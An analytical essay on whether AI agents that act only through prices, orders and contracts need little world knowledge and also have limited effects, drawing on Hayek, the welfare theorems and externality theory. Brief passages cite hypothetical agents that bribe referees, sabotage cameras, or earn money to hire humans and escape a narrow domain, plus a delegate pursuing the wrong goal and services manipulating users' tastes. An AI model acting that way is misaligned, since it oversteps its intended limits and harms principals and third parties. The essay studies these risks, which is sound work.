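# Whether acting through markets limits what an AI agent affects or only what it needs to know

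## What an agent must know and what its actions change

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. When an agent works in the economy, much of what it does is buying, selling and contracting. Its market interface is the channel of prices, orders, payments and contracts through which it learns about the economy and acts on it. An interface-bounded optimiser is an agent that pursues its goal using only the information and actions this channel provides. An example would be a purchasing program whose only contact with the world is reading price lists and placing orders.

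Some arguments for AI risk imply that an agent must model the whole world to do any real task superbly. A reply drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek is that prices let an agent act well on local knowledge. But Hayek's own example is evidence that an agent can still change much of the world while knowing little about it.

### The argument for modelling the whole world

The argument has three steps, the first of which is that almost every real problem is entangled with many other things. *real is rich*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the safety of advanced AI, uses chess as an example. The official game has sixty-four squares and fixed rules, but in a real game a player can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, swap pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A companion entry, *rich domain*, defines a domain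 as rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily rule out, from its known mechanics, that an agent will bring about some event.

These connections can create obstacles for an agent. A strike, a storm or a new tariff can each ruin a delivery schedule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Part of its case, set out in *The Problem*, is that a large and surprising world keeps upsetting plans, so an agent can complete long and complex tasks only if it has general skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them.

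The argument's conclusion is that the agent that does best is the one whose model covers everything, because anything may turn out to be an obstacle or an opportunity. On this view, an agent that excels at making cans would end up with a model of mining, labour politics and the weather. But even if any event might matter to a decision, it does not follow that the agent must represent each event separately, since a good summary might be enough.

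The nearest thing to a proof comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an environment with a finite set of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the whole state and receives goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence. A failure rate *δ* measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: at *δ* = 0.5 it succeeds at least half as often as the best agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone are enough to recover every transition probability, with an error of at most

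$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Because the agent is competent, its choice reveals which goal is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability of a transition. For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.5 that can handle 401 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.05. In this sense the agent contains a model of its environment, whatever its design. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. The models they recovered grew more accurate as the agents managed longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

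The result covers only the environment that the modeller defines, and the proof gives no rule for what to include in it. The plain-language summary of the same work, *General agents need world models*, describes an accurate model of the task and compares it to a chess player's grasp of the board, the moves and the opponent. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, which no buyer in a market does, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. They also prove that an agent seeking only the immediate result of its next action needs no model, and can act optimally while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

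### Hayek's reply and the price of tin

Hayek was writing about governments and firms, not AI agents. In the socialist calculation debate, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planned economy could match the results of a market, while Hayek and Ludwig von Mises argued that no planner could obtain the necessary information. As part of this debate, Hayek (1945) asked in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* how much the "man on the spot", such as a factory manager, has to know about distant events.

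Hayek accepts the premise of entanglement almost entirely. He says hardly anything happens anywhere that might not bear on the manager's decision. But the manager "need not know of these events as such, nor of all their effects". He needs to know only how much harder or easier it has become to obtain the things he uses, compared with the alternatives. In Hayek's example, tin has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The higher price makes users of tin economise, and they do not have to know which of these happened.

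In a hypothetical example, a can-maker uses tin at $20 a kilo because the substitute metal, which it could use kilo for kilo, costs $25. Then a mine floods on another continent, or an electronics firm finds a new use for tin, and the price of tin rises to $30. The manager switches to the substitute, which saves $500,000 a year on the 100 tonnes the company needs, compared with staying with tin. He does not know why tin rose, but at these prices a complete model of the world tin industry would have led him to the same choice.

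The example depends on the switch being cheap to make and to reverse. A switch that required $1 million of new machinery would pay off only if tin stayed at $30 for more than two years. The cause would then matter, because engineers may pump out a flooded mine by the spring, whereas a new use for tin may last for decades. A futures market in tin would give the manager part of the answer through another price. Where no such market exists, a manager who knew the cause would have an advantage. This fits the finding of Richens and colleagues that an agent needs a model when its goals take many steps to reach.

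Later economists put Hayek's point into mathematical form. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht, 2023) explains their results in reply to the suggestion that AI might rescue central planning. Leonid Hurwicz proposed measuring the information an economic system needs by the size of the messages it must send. In Albrecht's example, three buyers value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers can supply it for $0, $1 and $2. Someone who knows everything announces a price of $1.50 and a trade for each person: the buyers at $3 and $2 buy, the sellers at $0 and $1 sell, and the other two do nothing. Each person checks only the price and their own trade, and agrees. The announcement contains six numbers, the price and five trades, because purchases must equal sales and so the sixth trade follows from the others. Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no system can reach efficient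 outcomes with less information than a competitive market uses. Jordan proved in 1982 that the competitive market is the only system that can reach them with so little.

Hayek's essay and the later theorems give good support to the claim that an agent using prices can act well without modelling the rest of the economy. But acting well is a lower standard than excelling. Hayek wrote that the users of tin move in the right direction, and that their adjustments are probably never perfect. An agent that has to outdo every rival over many years may still gain from a broad model of the world, so the whole-world argument has some force in that case. It fails as a claim about every real task, because many firms make good cans without a theory of mining.

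### What the switch changes

The can-maker's decision affects others outside its factory, because the 100 tonnes of tin it no longer buys can go to someone else, perhaps a solder maker who has no substitute. A single firm of this size is a price-taker, meaning it is too small for its own trades to move the market price. But if five hundred can-makers see the same prices and make the same switch, they shift 50,000 tonnes of demand from tin to the substitute metal. The price of tin then falls back from $30 to $28, and the price of the substitute rises from $25 to $27, which is still cheaper than tin.

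A bicycle factory that uses 400 tonnes of the substitute a year now pays $800,000 more for it. The factory never bought tin, and its managers may never learn why the price rose. The higher price also makes a second pit profitable at a mine that supplies the substitute, so the owners dig it.

The bicycle factory's higher bill is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only by changing the prices they face. What the factory loses on its 400 tonnes, the sellers of the metal gain. The new pit may do a different kind of harm. If its run-off kills the fish in a river and the mine's owners pay the fishermen nothing, the loss is an externality, an effect of one party's action on another's welfare or production for which the acting party neither pays nor receives payment. It arises from a missing market, which means that something people value, here the cleanliness of the river, is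 not traded and so has no price. Prices reflect only people's decisions to buy or sell, as Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* points out, and so they turn some knowledge into usable information and leave the rest out. The can-maker's invoice includes the miners' wages and the fuel for their trucks, but not the loss of the fish.

### From knowing little to changing little

The impact claim is that an agent that relies on prices also has limited effects. "Limited" can mean that the effects do not spread far, or that the agent pays for every real cost it causes, even if its effects reach around the world.

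We can reconstruct the step from the knowledge claim to the impact claim as follows. An agent that relies on prices knows only its own part of the economy. It can plan only about what it knows, so its plans, and therefore its effects, are confined to that part. Hayek does not make this argument. The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes close to it in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a late 2023 essay in Understanding AI that uses Hayek's ideas to argue against fears of an AI takeover. Lee argues that much economically important knowledge is held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations, so no single system will master everything and power will remain widely distributed. But his subject is how dominant one AI could become. He does not discuss an agent that can only trade, or claim that a firm has small effects because it follows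 prices.

The reconstructed argument fails at its last step, which infers what an agent causes from what it plans. The can-makers planned for cheaper cans, but they also caused a new pit to open. Hayek wrote that the effect of a change in tin would "rapidly spread throughout the whole economic system", reaching the substitutes for tin, the substitutes for those substitutes and the goods that manufacturers make from them. Most of the people making these changes would know nothing of the original cause.

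The extent form of the impact claim conflicts with the reason the knowledge claim holds. The can-maker can ignore the flooded mine because the flood's effects reach it as a higher price. Its own decisions also affect the bicycle factory through prices. If each firm's actions affected only what that firm could see, prices would contain no information about distant events, and the can-maker's manager would have to find out about the flood for himself.

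Trade also widens what an agent can do. Arbital's *Real-world domain* contrasts a robotic driver that only steers, accelerates and brakes with one that runs a hedge fund and uses the money to hire a human driver. The second robot has left the narrow domain of driving for one in which it can use any method that works, and it did so through the ordinary market actions of earning money and hiring someone. One of the chess player's tricks, bribing the referees, also requires only a payment.

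Knowledge and effect can therefore vary separately, and it is easy to find a case for each combination.

| | Small effect | Wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow knowledge** | One can-maker that switches metals | All the tin users who respond to the same price |
| **Broad knowledge** | An economist who understands the whole tin market and trades nothing | A central planner who knows the whole economy and allocates its tin |

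A crowd of tin users is not an agent, and each member changes very little. But if all five hundred can-makers rented the same purchasing program, that single program would redirect 50,000 tonnes of metal based on two prices, with no more information than one manager had. The economist and the planner are figures from Hayek's essay, where he imagines a mind that possesses all the facts in order to argue that no real planner does. They differ in what they control. A planner who lost most of that knowledge but kept the authority would still have wide effects, though probably worse ones.

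The cost form of the impact claim holds up better in the tin example. The can-maker pays for the labour and fuel that go into its metal without knowing anything about the mine. Albrecht's six numbers show that the outcome is efficient for the six traders, but they leave out the harm to a seventh person who lives beside a seller's factory and breathes its smoke. The cost form holds only if prices also include costs to people outside the trade, a condition economists state precisely in the first welfare theorem.

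## Theory: when prices charge an agent for every cost it causes

The first welfare theorem is the best argument economics has for the cost form of the impact claim. Under certain assumptions, if everyone pursues their own interest at the going prices, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently gave the modern proof in 1951, and Debreu included it in his 1959 book *Theory of Value*. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, traces the question to Adam Smith, who asked whether markets can promote the common good when people act without regard for others or knowledge of them. An interface-bounded optimiser also acts without that regard or knowledge.

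### The theorem and its proof

The model begins with a list of every good in the economy (Debreu, 1983, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*). A firm's production plan *y* gives one number for each good, positive for what the firm makes and negative for what it uses up. Before the flood, the can-maker might turn 100 tonnes of tin and 20,000 hours of work into 4 million cans. A second list, *p*, gives the price of each good. Multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results gives *p·y*, the firm's profit. With tin at $20 a kilo, work at $25 an hour and cans at 70 cents each, the profit is $300,000.

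An economy is in equilibrium at prices *p* when three conditions hold:

- Each firm *j* chooses the plan *y<sub>j</sub>* that earns the highest profit *p·y<sub>j</sub>* among the plans its technology allows.
- Each consumer *i* chooses the bundle of goods *x<sub>i</sub>* that she likes best among those she can afford. Her income *w<sub>i</sub>* is the value of what she owns at the start plus her share of the firms' profits.
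- For every good, total consumption equals the total stock at the start, *e*, plus what firms add or use up.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose another feasible allocation, with bundles *x′* and plans *y′*, makes Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income, because otherwise she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income. If Bob's cost less, he could have bought it and spent the change on something extra, and so ended up better off than with the bundle he chose. (This step assumes that people can always gain from a little more of something.) Adding up over all consumers gives

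$$\sum_i p\cdot x_i' \;>\; \sum_i w_i \;=\; p\cdot e+\sum_j p\cdot y_j$$

Each firm has already chosen its most profitable plan, so *p·y′<sub>j</sub>* is no larger than *p·y<sub>j</sub>*. It follows that

$$\sum_i p\cdot x_i' \;>\; p\cdot e+\sum_j p\cdot y_j'$$

But the new allocation is feasible, so the goods people consume in it are exactly the stock plus what firms add. Both must therefore have the same total value at the same prices, so the supposed improvement cannot exist.

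The step about Ann assumes that her welfare depends only on her own bundle. If smoke from a factory reaches her house, she could be better off with the same bundle once the factory closes. Her new bundle would then cost no more than the old one, and the first inequality would fail.

Her step also requires complete markets, in which everything she cares about has a price. The two assumptions overlap, because Arrow showed in 1969 that an externality can be treated as a good with a missing market. Completeness is a strong assumption, since the model treats the same object as a different good at each date, in each place and in each set of circumstances. In one of Geanakoplos's examples, an apple in New York is a different good depending on how much it is snowing in Paris. Complete markets would also strengthen the knowledge claim, because the can-maker could look up today's price for tin to be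 delivered in three years if the mine is still flooded, and decide on its new machinery without studying the mine.

Price-taking matters most in the firms' step, where the old and new plans are valued at the same prices. A firm large enough to raise the price of cans by making fewer of them would not compare its plans that way, so it might choose one that is less profitable at fixed prices.

The proof assumes that the economy is in equilibrium. In 1954, Arrow and Debreu gave general conditions under which an equilibrium exists, but they did not show that an economy will reach one. Léon Walras, who founded the theory in the 1870s, suggested that it would, because prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where supply exceeds demand. Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz could prove this only for some kinds of economy. An agent that buys while prices are still adjusting may pay more or less than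 the cost it causes.

### What an agent pays for without knowing it

In equilibrium, the price of an input equals the value of what others give up when the agent uses a little more of it. If tin is $20 a kilo, a solder maker keeps buying it until the last kilo adds only $20 to the value of its solder, after other expenses. When a can-maker takes one more kilo, the economy loses about $20 worth of solder, which is also what the can-maker pays for the tin. The can-maker's purchasing program can account for this loss without knowing that solder exists, because it only has to compare the price with what the extra kilo would add to the value of its cans, after other expenses. If it expects the kilo to add $18, it won't buy. If it expects $26, it will, and the $6 profit is how much more the extra cans are worth than the lost solder.

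The proof also provides a test for a new agent. Suppose the rest of the economy is in equilibrium at prices *p* and the agent adds a plan *y*. The same argument, with *y* included, shows that the change can make someone better off and nobody worse off only if *p·y* is greater than zero. A plan that loses money at those prices must therefore leave someone worse off or benefit nobody, however people share out the results. An agent can avoid all such plans by avoiding losses, even if it has no model of other people and no concern for them.

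This is a strong result for the cost form, and it removes much of what a designer would otherwise have to build into the agent, but it is exact only for small changes. A buyer that takes half the world's tin deprives others of kilos they valued far above the original price. The market also doesn't require anyone to compensate those who lose from a profitable plan, even though the plan's gains may be large enough to compensate them all.

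### Harm in an efficient economy

The theorem does not support the extent form of the impact claim. If every assumption holds, the economy is efficient both before and after the five hundred can-makers switch metals, even though the switch raises the bicycle factory's costs. The proof compares an equilibrium with other allocations that were possible at the time, not with the situation before an agent arrived. An agent can therefore help move the economy from one efficient state to a very different one.

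Geanakoplos recalls that Arrow considered unintended consequences the most important idea in the social sciences. In the same theory, for example, firms that each try to raise their profits compete so hard that the profits disappear.

People can also suffer severely from price changes. A hypothetical family earns $400 a year and spends it all on grain at $1 a kilo, which buys 400 kilos. It needs 300 to survive. Then thousands of distilleries, each too small to affect the price on its own, start buying grain to make fuel, and the price doubles. The family can now afford only 200 kilos.

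The distilleries have paid the full price for every kilo, and nobody has suffered an externality. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because the family can eat more only if someone else has less, even if that only means a driver gives up a few trips. The price reflects the family's loss, but only as measured by what the family can pay. A distillery's bill is the same whether its grain would otherwise have fed a starving family or gone into a rich household's whisky.

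An older proof makes the role of money more precise. Oskar Lange, one of Hayek's opponents in the calculation debate, argued in 1942 that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, where utility is a number representing how well off a person is. Each person's weight is one divided by the utility an extra dollar would give them. His version needs extra assumptions, including that each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Suppose two people have the same tastes and utility rises with the logarithm of income. An extra dollar then adds a hundred times as much utility for someone with $1,000 a year as for someone with $100,000. The weights cancel this difference, so the richer person's utility counts a hundred times as much.

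An economy in which one person owns everything and wants to keep it all is Pareto efficient. Economists have long recognised this limit of Pareto's criterion. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, noted that economists had turned to the criterion because they could not agree on how to compare different people's welfare. He also cited the argument of Abram Bergson, Lange and Paul Samuelson that it cannot guide social policy.

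The usual reply relies on the second welfare theorem. Debreu explains that, under further conditions, any efficient state is an equilibrium at some set of prices. A government could therefore redistribute what people own at the start, then let the market produce a fairer outcome that is also efficient. This would protect the family, but only if someone carried out the redistribution. The purchasing program would have no reason to do so, and its market interface would not show whether anyone had.

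Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects to treating distribution as something to correct afterwards. Ruan argues that the social value of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a large share of valuable cognitive work, depends on who owns it, even when the technology is the same. The argument is conceptual, with no formal model, and it does not refute the second theorem, which is about what redistribution could achieve. It is stronger as a warning about practice. If AI replaces much paid work, many people could lose the income that makes their needs count in the market, even if every price remained correct.

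### The theorem with AI agents in the economy

The classical model divides the economy into people, whose welfare counts, and equipment, whose welfare does not. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems may not fit either category. Before trading starts, the model assigns each system one of four roles. A tool has no welfare, and technology fixes what it does. A delegate chooses on behalf of someone else, called its principal, and has no welfare that counts. An "agent", in Perrier's narrower sense, has welfare that counts because it directs its own economic decisions. A welfare subject has welfare that counts for another reason, such as being conscious. Perrier does not claim that any present AI system belongs in either of the last two groups.

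Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on these assignments. Suppose an AI system has $50 million and wants only to own tin. It buys 2,500 tonnes at $20 a kilo and leaves the metal in a warehouse. If the system's welfare counts, taking the tin away would harm it, and the outcome can be efficient. If only people's welfare counts, giving the tin to people who could use it would benefit them and harm no one who counts, so the outcome is inefficient even though the system paid the full price. The cost form of the impact claim therefore depends on a decision, not settled by prices, about whose losses count as costs.

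Perrier also broadens what welfare depends on. In place of a bundle *x<sub>i</sub>* alone, each person's welfare is *W<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, s)*. Here *r<sub>i</sub>* stands for rights that affect the person's autonomy, such as what she may decide for herself, and *s* for institutions such as rules on liability and manipulation. The theorem keeps price-taking and the assumption that people can always gain from a little more of something. It adds these conditions:

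- The assignment of roles is settled before trading begins.
- Every right that matters to someone's welfare has a price, or the institutions assign or protect it.
- A delegate either has the same goal as its principal or faces a charge that corrects its choices.
- Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs, tastes or autonomy unless they pay for the effect or institutions govern it.
- Every exchange has priced terms for where a good came from, its quality, who is liable for it and whether any AI involved is aligned.

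If all the conditions hold, the equilibrium is efficient for everyone whose welfare counts, compared with other allocations under the same institutions. The proof is essentially the one given above, with rights added to the bundles. The result reduces to the classical theorem when every AI system is a tool, rights do not vary, and verification is complete.

The condition on delegates applies directly to the purchasing program. Let *U* be the program's objective, *W* its owner's welfare, and *D = U − W* the difference between them, with all three measured on the same scale. If *z*<sup>#</sup> is the affordable bundle that is best for the owner and *z*<sup>†</sup> is the one the program chooses, then under mild technical conditions

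$$W(z^{\#})-W(z^{\dagger})\;\le\;2\,\sup_z |D(z)|$$

The right-hand side is twice the largest error the program makes in valuing any affordable bundle. If the program is never wrong by more than $5,000, its owner loses at most $10,000 by delegating, because the program could overrate its choice by $5,000 and underrate the best bundle by the same amount. The bound covers only the owner's loss, so a program with no error could still help to price a family out of the grain market.

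Much of the result follows from the definitions. Perrier defines an adequate correction for a delegate whose goal differs from its principal's as a charge that makes every choice of the delegate one of the principal's own best choices. This assumes that the delegate's misalignment has already been solved, at least within the principal's budget. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of how a system was trained as remedies, but the theorem does not show that they would produce such a charge. Harmful manipulation is also ruled out by assumption. The definition of equilibrium requires every right and institution that affects welfare to be priced, assigned or protected, and the condition on manipulation excludes the remaining harmful channels.

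Holding institutions fixed also makes efficiency easier to achieve, because Perrier compares an equilibrium only with allocations under the existing law. If that law gives people no right to refuse personalised persuasion, the equilibrium can still count as efficient even when a new law would benefit everyone. Perrier also does not prove that an equilibrium meeting all the paper's conditions exists, and leaves that question to later work.

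The theorem still holds despite these limits, and Perrier presents it partly as a diagnostic. When a condition fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Three examples in the paper show how the guarantee could fail while supply still equals demand. In the first, a purchasing delegate learns its owner's wishes from noisy feedback and pursues the wrong goal. In the second, AI-generated certificates become so convincing that genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. In the third, a company offers a cheap AI service that also shapes its users' attention and tastes. The users may be worse off despite the low price, because the company does not have to buy the right to change what they want.

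## Theory: externalities and missing markets

The first welfare theorem assumes that everything people care about has a price. Economists were studying what happens when some prices are missing long before Arrow and Debreu proved it. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the Cambridge economist Pigou compared two returns on the same investment. The private net product is what an extra unit of resources earns for the person who invests it, and the social net product is what that unit adds for everyone. Self-interested investors move resources until private returns are equal in every industry, but Pigou argued that a country's income is largest when social returns are equal. The two arrangements match only if investors collect every benefit they create and pay for all the damage they do.

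### Private and social cost

Pigou found that private returns can be higher or lower than the returns to society. Factory smoke in a large town damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on laundry, cleaning and artificial light. A landowner who keeps game lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. In contrast, a lamp at a private door also lights the street, and scientific research leads to inventions that other people copy. If investors consider only private returns, they will put too much into smoky factories and too little into research.

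A hypothetical smelter shows how large the gap can be. An AI agent runs it and sells the metal at $100 a tonne, a price its own output is too small to move. Making *q* tonnes costs 20*q* + *q*²/2 dollars, so each extra tonne costs about 20 + *q* dollars. The agent expands output until the next tonne would cost $100, at 80 tonnes. Revenue is then $8,000, cost is $4,800 and profit is $3,200.

The smoke from each tonne does $30 of harm to the neighbours, or $2,400 in total. The social surplus, meaning the value of the output minus all its costs, whoever bears them, is therefore $800. An agent that counted the neighbours' losses as its own would stop at 50 tonnes, where the private cost of another tonne ($70) plus the harm ($30) equals the price. Profit would fall by $450 to $2,750, but the harm would fall by $900 to $1,500, so the surplus would rise to $1,250.

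Some gaps arise between the two parties to a contract. Pigou describes tenant farmers who, as a lease runs out, take so much from the soil that the yield stays low for years. The landlord can respond with better terms, such as a penalty for land returned in poor condition. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent can rewrite a contract that rewards the agent for wearing out the owner's equipment. But no change in the terms between the smelter and its customers would help the neighbours, because they are not parties to the sale. Pigou proposed that the state tax the harmful activity in cases like this.

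### Why nobody sells the right to make smoke

The neighbours could in principle have a contract of their own. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, worked out what a full set of such contracts would look like. He treated the effect on person *j* of person *i*'s use of good *k* as a separate good, with a price *P<sub>jik</sub>*. With *n* people and *m* ordinary goods, there are *n*²*m* of these personal goods, so a village of 100 people and 10 goods would need 100,000 prices. The outcome is efficient if, for each user *i* and good *k*,

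$$\sum_j P_{jik} = q_k$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the ordinary price of the good. The sum includes the user's own benefit and a negative amount for everyone the use harms.

Suppose a log costs $4 and burning it is worth $5 to Ann, but her neighbours Bob and Carol would each pay $1 to avoid the smoke. Burning the log is worth $3 to the three of them together, less than the log's price, so Ann should not burn it. If there were also a market for smoke, she would not burn it, because she would have to pay $4 for the log and $1 to each neighbour, $6 in total. With only a market for logs, she pays $4 and burns it. Arrow gave several reasons why most markets for effects like smoke never appear.

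A seller has to be able to withhold the good from people who don't pay. Nobody can supply clean air to Bob and leave Carol, who lives next door, in the smoke. If Bob paid for a filter on Ann's chimney, Carol would benefit for free, so Bob and Carol each have a reason to wait for the other to pay.

Each personal good also has exactly one buyer and one seller. To separate this problem from the first, Arrow imagines a lighthouse keeper who knows when every ship will pass, with only one ship in range at a time. The keeper can switch off the light when a ship has not paid, so exclusion works perfectly. But there is no rival keeper or second ship to push the fee towards a competitive price, and the two sides may spend more on haggling than the light is worth. Arrow thought it might then be most efficient to provide the light free.

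Both parties must also be able to tell whether the event named in their contract has happened. For example, a neighbour cannot sell the smelter the right to cause her cough if she does not know whether the cough comes from the smelter or from the motorway.

Even when trade is possible, someone has to pay to organise it. In *Equilibrium market formation causes missing markets*, Heller and Chichilnisky (2011) credit Arrow with perhaps the first statement that markets exist because people decide to create them. Private parties will open a market only if the expected markup on its trades more than covers the cost of setting it up. If the smelter's $2,400 of harm falls on 2,400 households at $1 each, and negotiating with each household costs $5, no private broker will organise the trade, even though the harm is larger than most of the agent's profit.

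Arrow saw a missing market as the extreme case, in which these transaction costs are so high that the market is not worth having. The costs can also fall. For example, cheap sensors that traced smoke to its source would solve the problem of proving where it came from, but not the problem of supplying clean air to one house at a time.

He also suggested that social norms may develop partly to make up for missing markets. A human manager might cut the smoke because he would be ashamed to face his neighbours, even if it cost him money. An interface-bounded optimiser would follow such a norm only if its designers wrote it into its goal or if breaking it lost the agent business, for example when customers cancelled orders.

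### Hayek's concession

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), published a year before his example of the tin users, Hayek accepted that the harm from deforestation and factory smoke cannot be confined to the owner of the property. Someone responding to AI risk therefore cannot cite him for the claim that prices make an agent pay for all the costs it causes, at least where smoke and deforestation are concerned.

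The knowledge claim holds if acting well means serving the agent's own goal. The smelter's agent maximizes profit using only one selling price and its own costs, and a perfect model of the neighbours' lungs would not increase that profit. But if acting well means choosing the output that is best for everyone, the agent needs to know about the $30 of harm, which no price in its market interface includes. In the tin example, the two meanings lead to the same choice because the price of tin already reflects what other users would lose. Hayek's argument is strongest in cases like that one, and his concession shows that he did not think every case was like it.

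### Those who cannot bid

Some of those harmed could not take part in a market even if running it cost nothing. Animals and people not yet born have nothing to bid with, unlike the family in the grain example, which had at least $400 a year.

Buyers who have not been born cannot make offers today, but Arrow noted that most meaningful future transactions have no market today even between people who are already alive. A manufacturer could in theory buy steel now for delivery in ten years, but it does not know what it will be making by then, what rival materials will exist or whether the seller will still be in business. The most it would offer is therefore less than any seller would accept.

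Ownership can fill part of this gap. A seventy-year-old woman may plant oaks that will take a century to mature, because she can sell the young forest to someone who expects to sell it on. Through this chain of sales, what people will want in the next century can affect what she does today. The chain works only for things that someone can own and sell, and nobody can own a stable climate for fifty years and then charge the people who enjoy it.

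Animals appear in prices only through what people will pay for them, alive or dead. If the mine in the tin example paid the fishermen for every fish its run-off killed, its accounts would include the market value of the catch but nothing for the harm to the fish. A conservation charity could bid to keep the river clean, but its bid would depend on its donors' sympathy and income. Arrow wrote that it is a deep problem to decide which of other people's actions should count as affecting someone. If anything a person minds is an externality, so is private behaviour that merely offends the neighbours. He raised the possibility of excluding some preferences on moral grounds but did not decide which, and an AI agent could not decide this from prices alone.

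### Effects that work only through prices

Smoke is a technological externality because it directly changes what other people can produce or enjoy. The bicycle factory's higher metal bill is a pecuniary externality. Economists associate the distinction with Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954). Lee and Zeckhauser's *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982) credits him with showing that pecuniary externalities do not prevent an efficient outcome if everyone is a price-taker and markets are complete.

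Pigou had already defended the same idea against writers who wanted to count the lost value of old machines as a social cost of better ones, which would have been a reason to make railways compensate canals. Suppose a part made on an old machine has running costs of $6 and sells for $10. The machine's owner would keep running it at any price above $6, so a new machine can replace it only by bringing the price down to $6 or less. The owner then loses the $4 he used to earn on each part, but the buyer saves at least $4, so counting only the owner's loss would overstate the cost of better machines.

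Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, showed how much this argument depends on good information and complete markets. They imagine an economy in equilibrium with no taxes. The government puts a very small tax on one good and then compensates every household, so that each is exactly as well off as before. If the government has money left over, it could use it to make someone better off, and so the original equilibrium was not efficient. A subsidy provides the same test in the other direction. Their analysis follows the effects of the tax in three steps:

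1. Prices change, and people adjust what they buy and make. For a small change these adjustments hardly affect anyone's welfare, because everyone had already chosen the best amount. A can-maker that was using the right quantity of tin loses almost nothing by using one kilo less.
2. The new prices move money between buyers and sellers. Every purchase is also a sale, so one side's gain is the other side's loss and the total is zero.
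3. What remains is any change in the other things that affect people's welfare or firms' profits, which Greenwald and Stiglitz label *z*. Pollution is one example. Another is the average quality of a product when buyers cannot judge each item.

Let *R* be the money the government has left, *t* the tax, *π<sub>f</sub>* the profit of firm *f*, and *E<sub>h</sub>* the amount household *h* must spend to stay as well off as before. Starting from no tax, the result is

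$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\sum_f \frac{\partial \pi_f}{\partial z_f}\frac{dz_f}{dt}-\sum_h \frac{\partial E_h}{\partial z_h}\frac{dz_h}{dt}$$

If no *z* changes with the tax, the right-hand side is zero and the older view is correct. If some do, the right-hand side is zero only if the terms happen to cancel.

When information is imperfect, many of these variables do respond to prices. In one case Greenwald and Stiglitz examine, firms cannot tell which workers in the pool they hire from are skilled. If skilled workers respond more strongly to pay than others, a higher wage raises the average skill of the pool, which benefits every firm that hires from it. No firm considers this benefit when deciding how many people to hire.

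Insurance works in a similar way, because people who have cover take less care. Greenwald and Stiglitz use alcohol as an example, to which we can add hypothetical numbers. A million drivers buy ten million bottles of spirits a year. An AI agent that runs a distillery finds a cheaper method and sells 10,000 extra bottles, which lowers the price by one cent while other distilleries produce as much as before. Buyers save $100,000 on the original ten million bottles and sellers lose the same amount, so these effects cancel. The drivers who drink the extra bottles do $3 of damage per bottle to their own cars. Their insurance covers the $30,000, so every driver's premium rises by three cents. If the agent earns $1 on each extra bottle, its profit is $10,000 and society is about $20,000 worse off.

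The distillery changed a price by one cent, without emitting smoke or damaging anyone's property. This caused a loss because insurers could not see which drivers were drinking more. If insurers could adjust each driver's premium for drinking, drinkers would bear the cost and buy fewer bottles.

Missing markets for risk have a similar effect even when everyone has the same information. In a numerical example by Lee and Zeckhauser, two groups, here called farmers and fishers, each produce one good, and everyone enjoys both. Two kinds of year are equally likely. The farmers' effort produces twice as much in one kind as in the other, and the fishers have their good years when the farmers have bad ones. Everyone must divide their effort between preparing for the two kinds of year before knowing which will come, and nobody can buy insurance.

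In equilibrium, people protect themselves by preparing heavily for their own bad years, and everyone's expected utility is 1.2091. If they all shifted some effort to their good years, it would rise to 1.2106. The two groups would then insure each other through prices, because the farmers' bigger harvest makes food cheaper in the years when the fishers are poor, and the fishers do the same for the farmers. But no single farmer can move the price of food, so none of them includes this benefit in their plans.

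The gain is only about 0.1 per cent, and in a second example with different numbers everyone would do better by taking less risk. The result therefore does not establish a general rule about whether markets lead people to take too much or too little risk.

Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that these effects persist even when each agent is tiny. As an economy grows, one agent's trades move prices less, but each price change affects more people, and the two effects offset each other. In a country with two million drivers, the same 10,000 bottles would lower the price by half a cent and add a cent and a half to each premium, so the damage would still be $30,000. A price-taker can therefore still cause this kind of harm, although it would be almost impossible for any one person to notice.

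Greenwald and Stiglitz say that practically all economies have incomplete markets and imperfect information. Their result is therefore a serious problem for the cost form of the impact claim, because an agent could still impose real costs on strangers through prices even if every factory paid for its smoke. Stiglitz's *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (1991) reviews what the result means for both welfare theorems.

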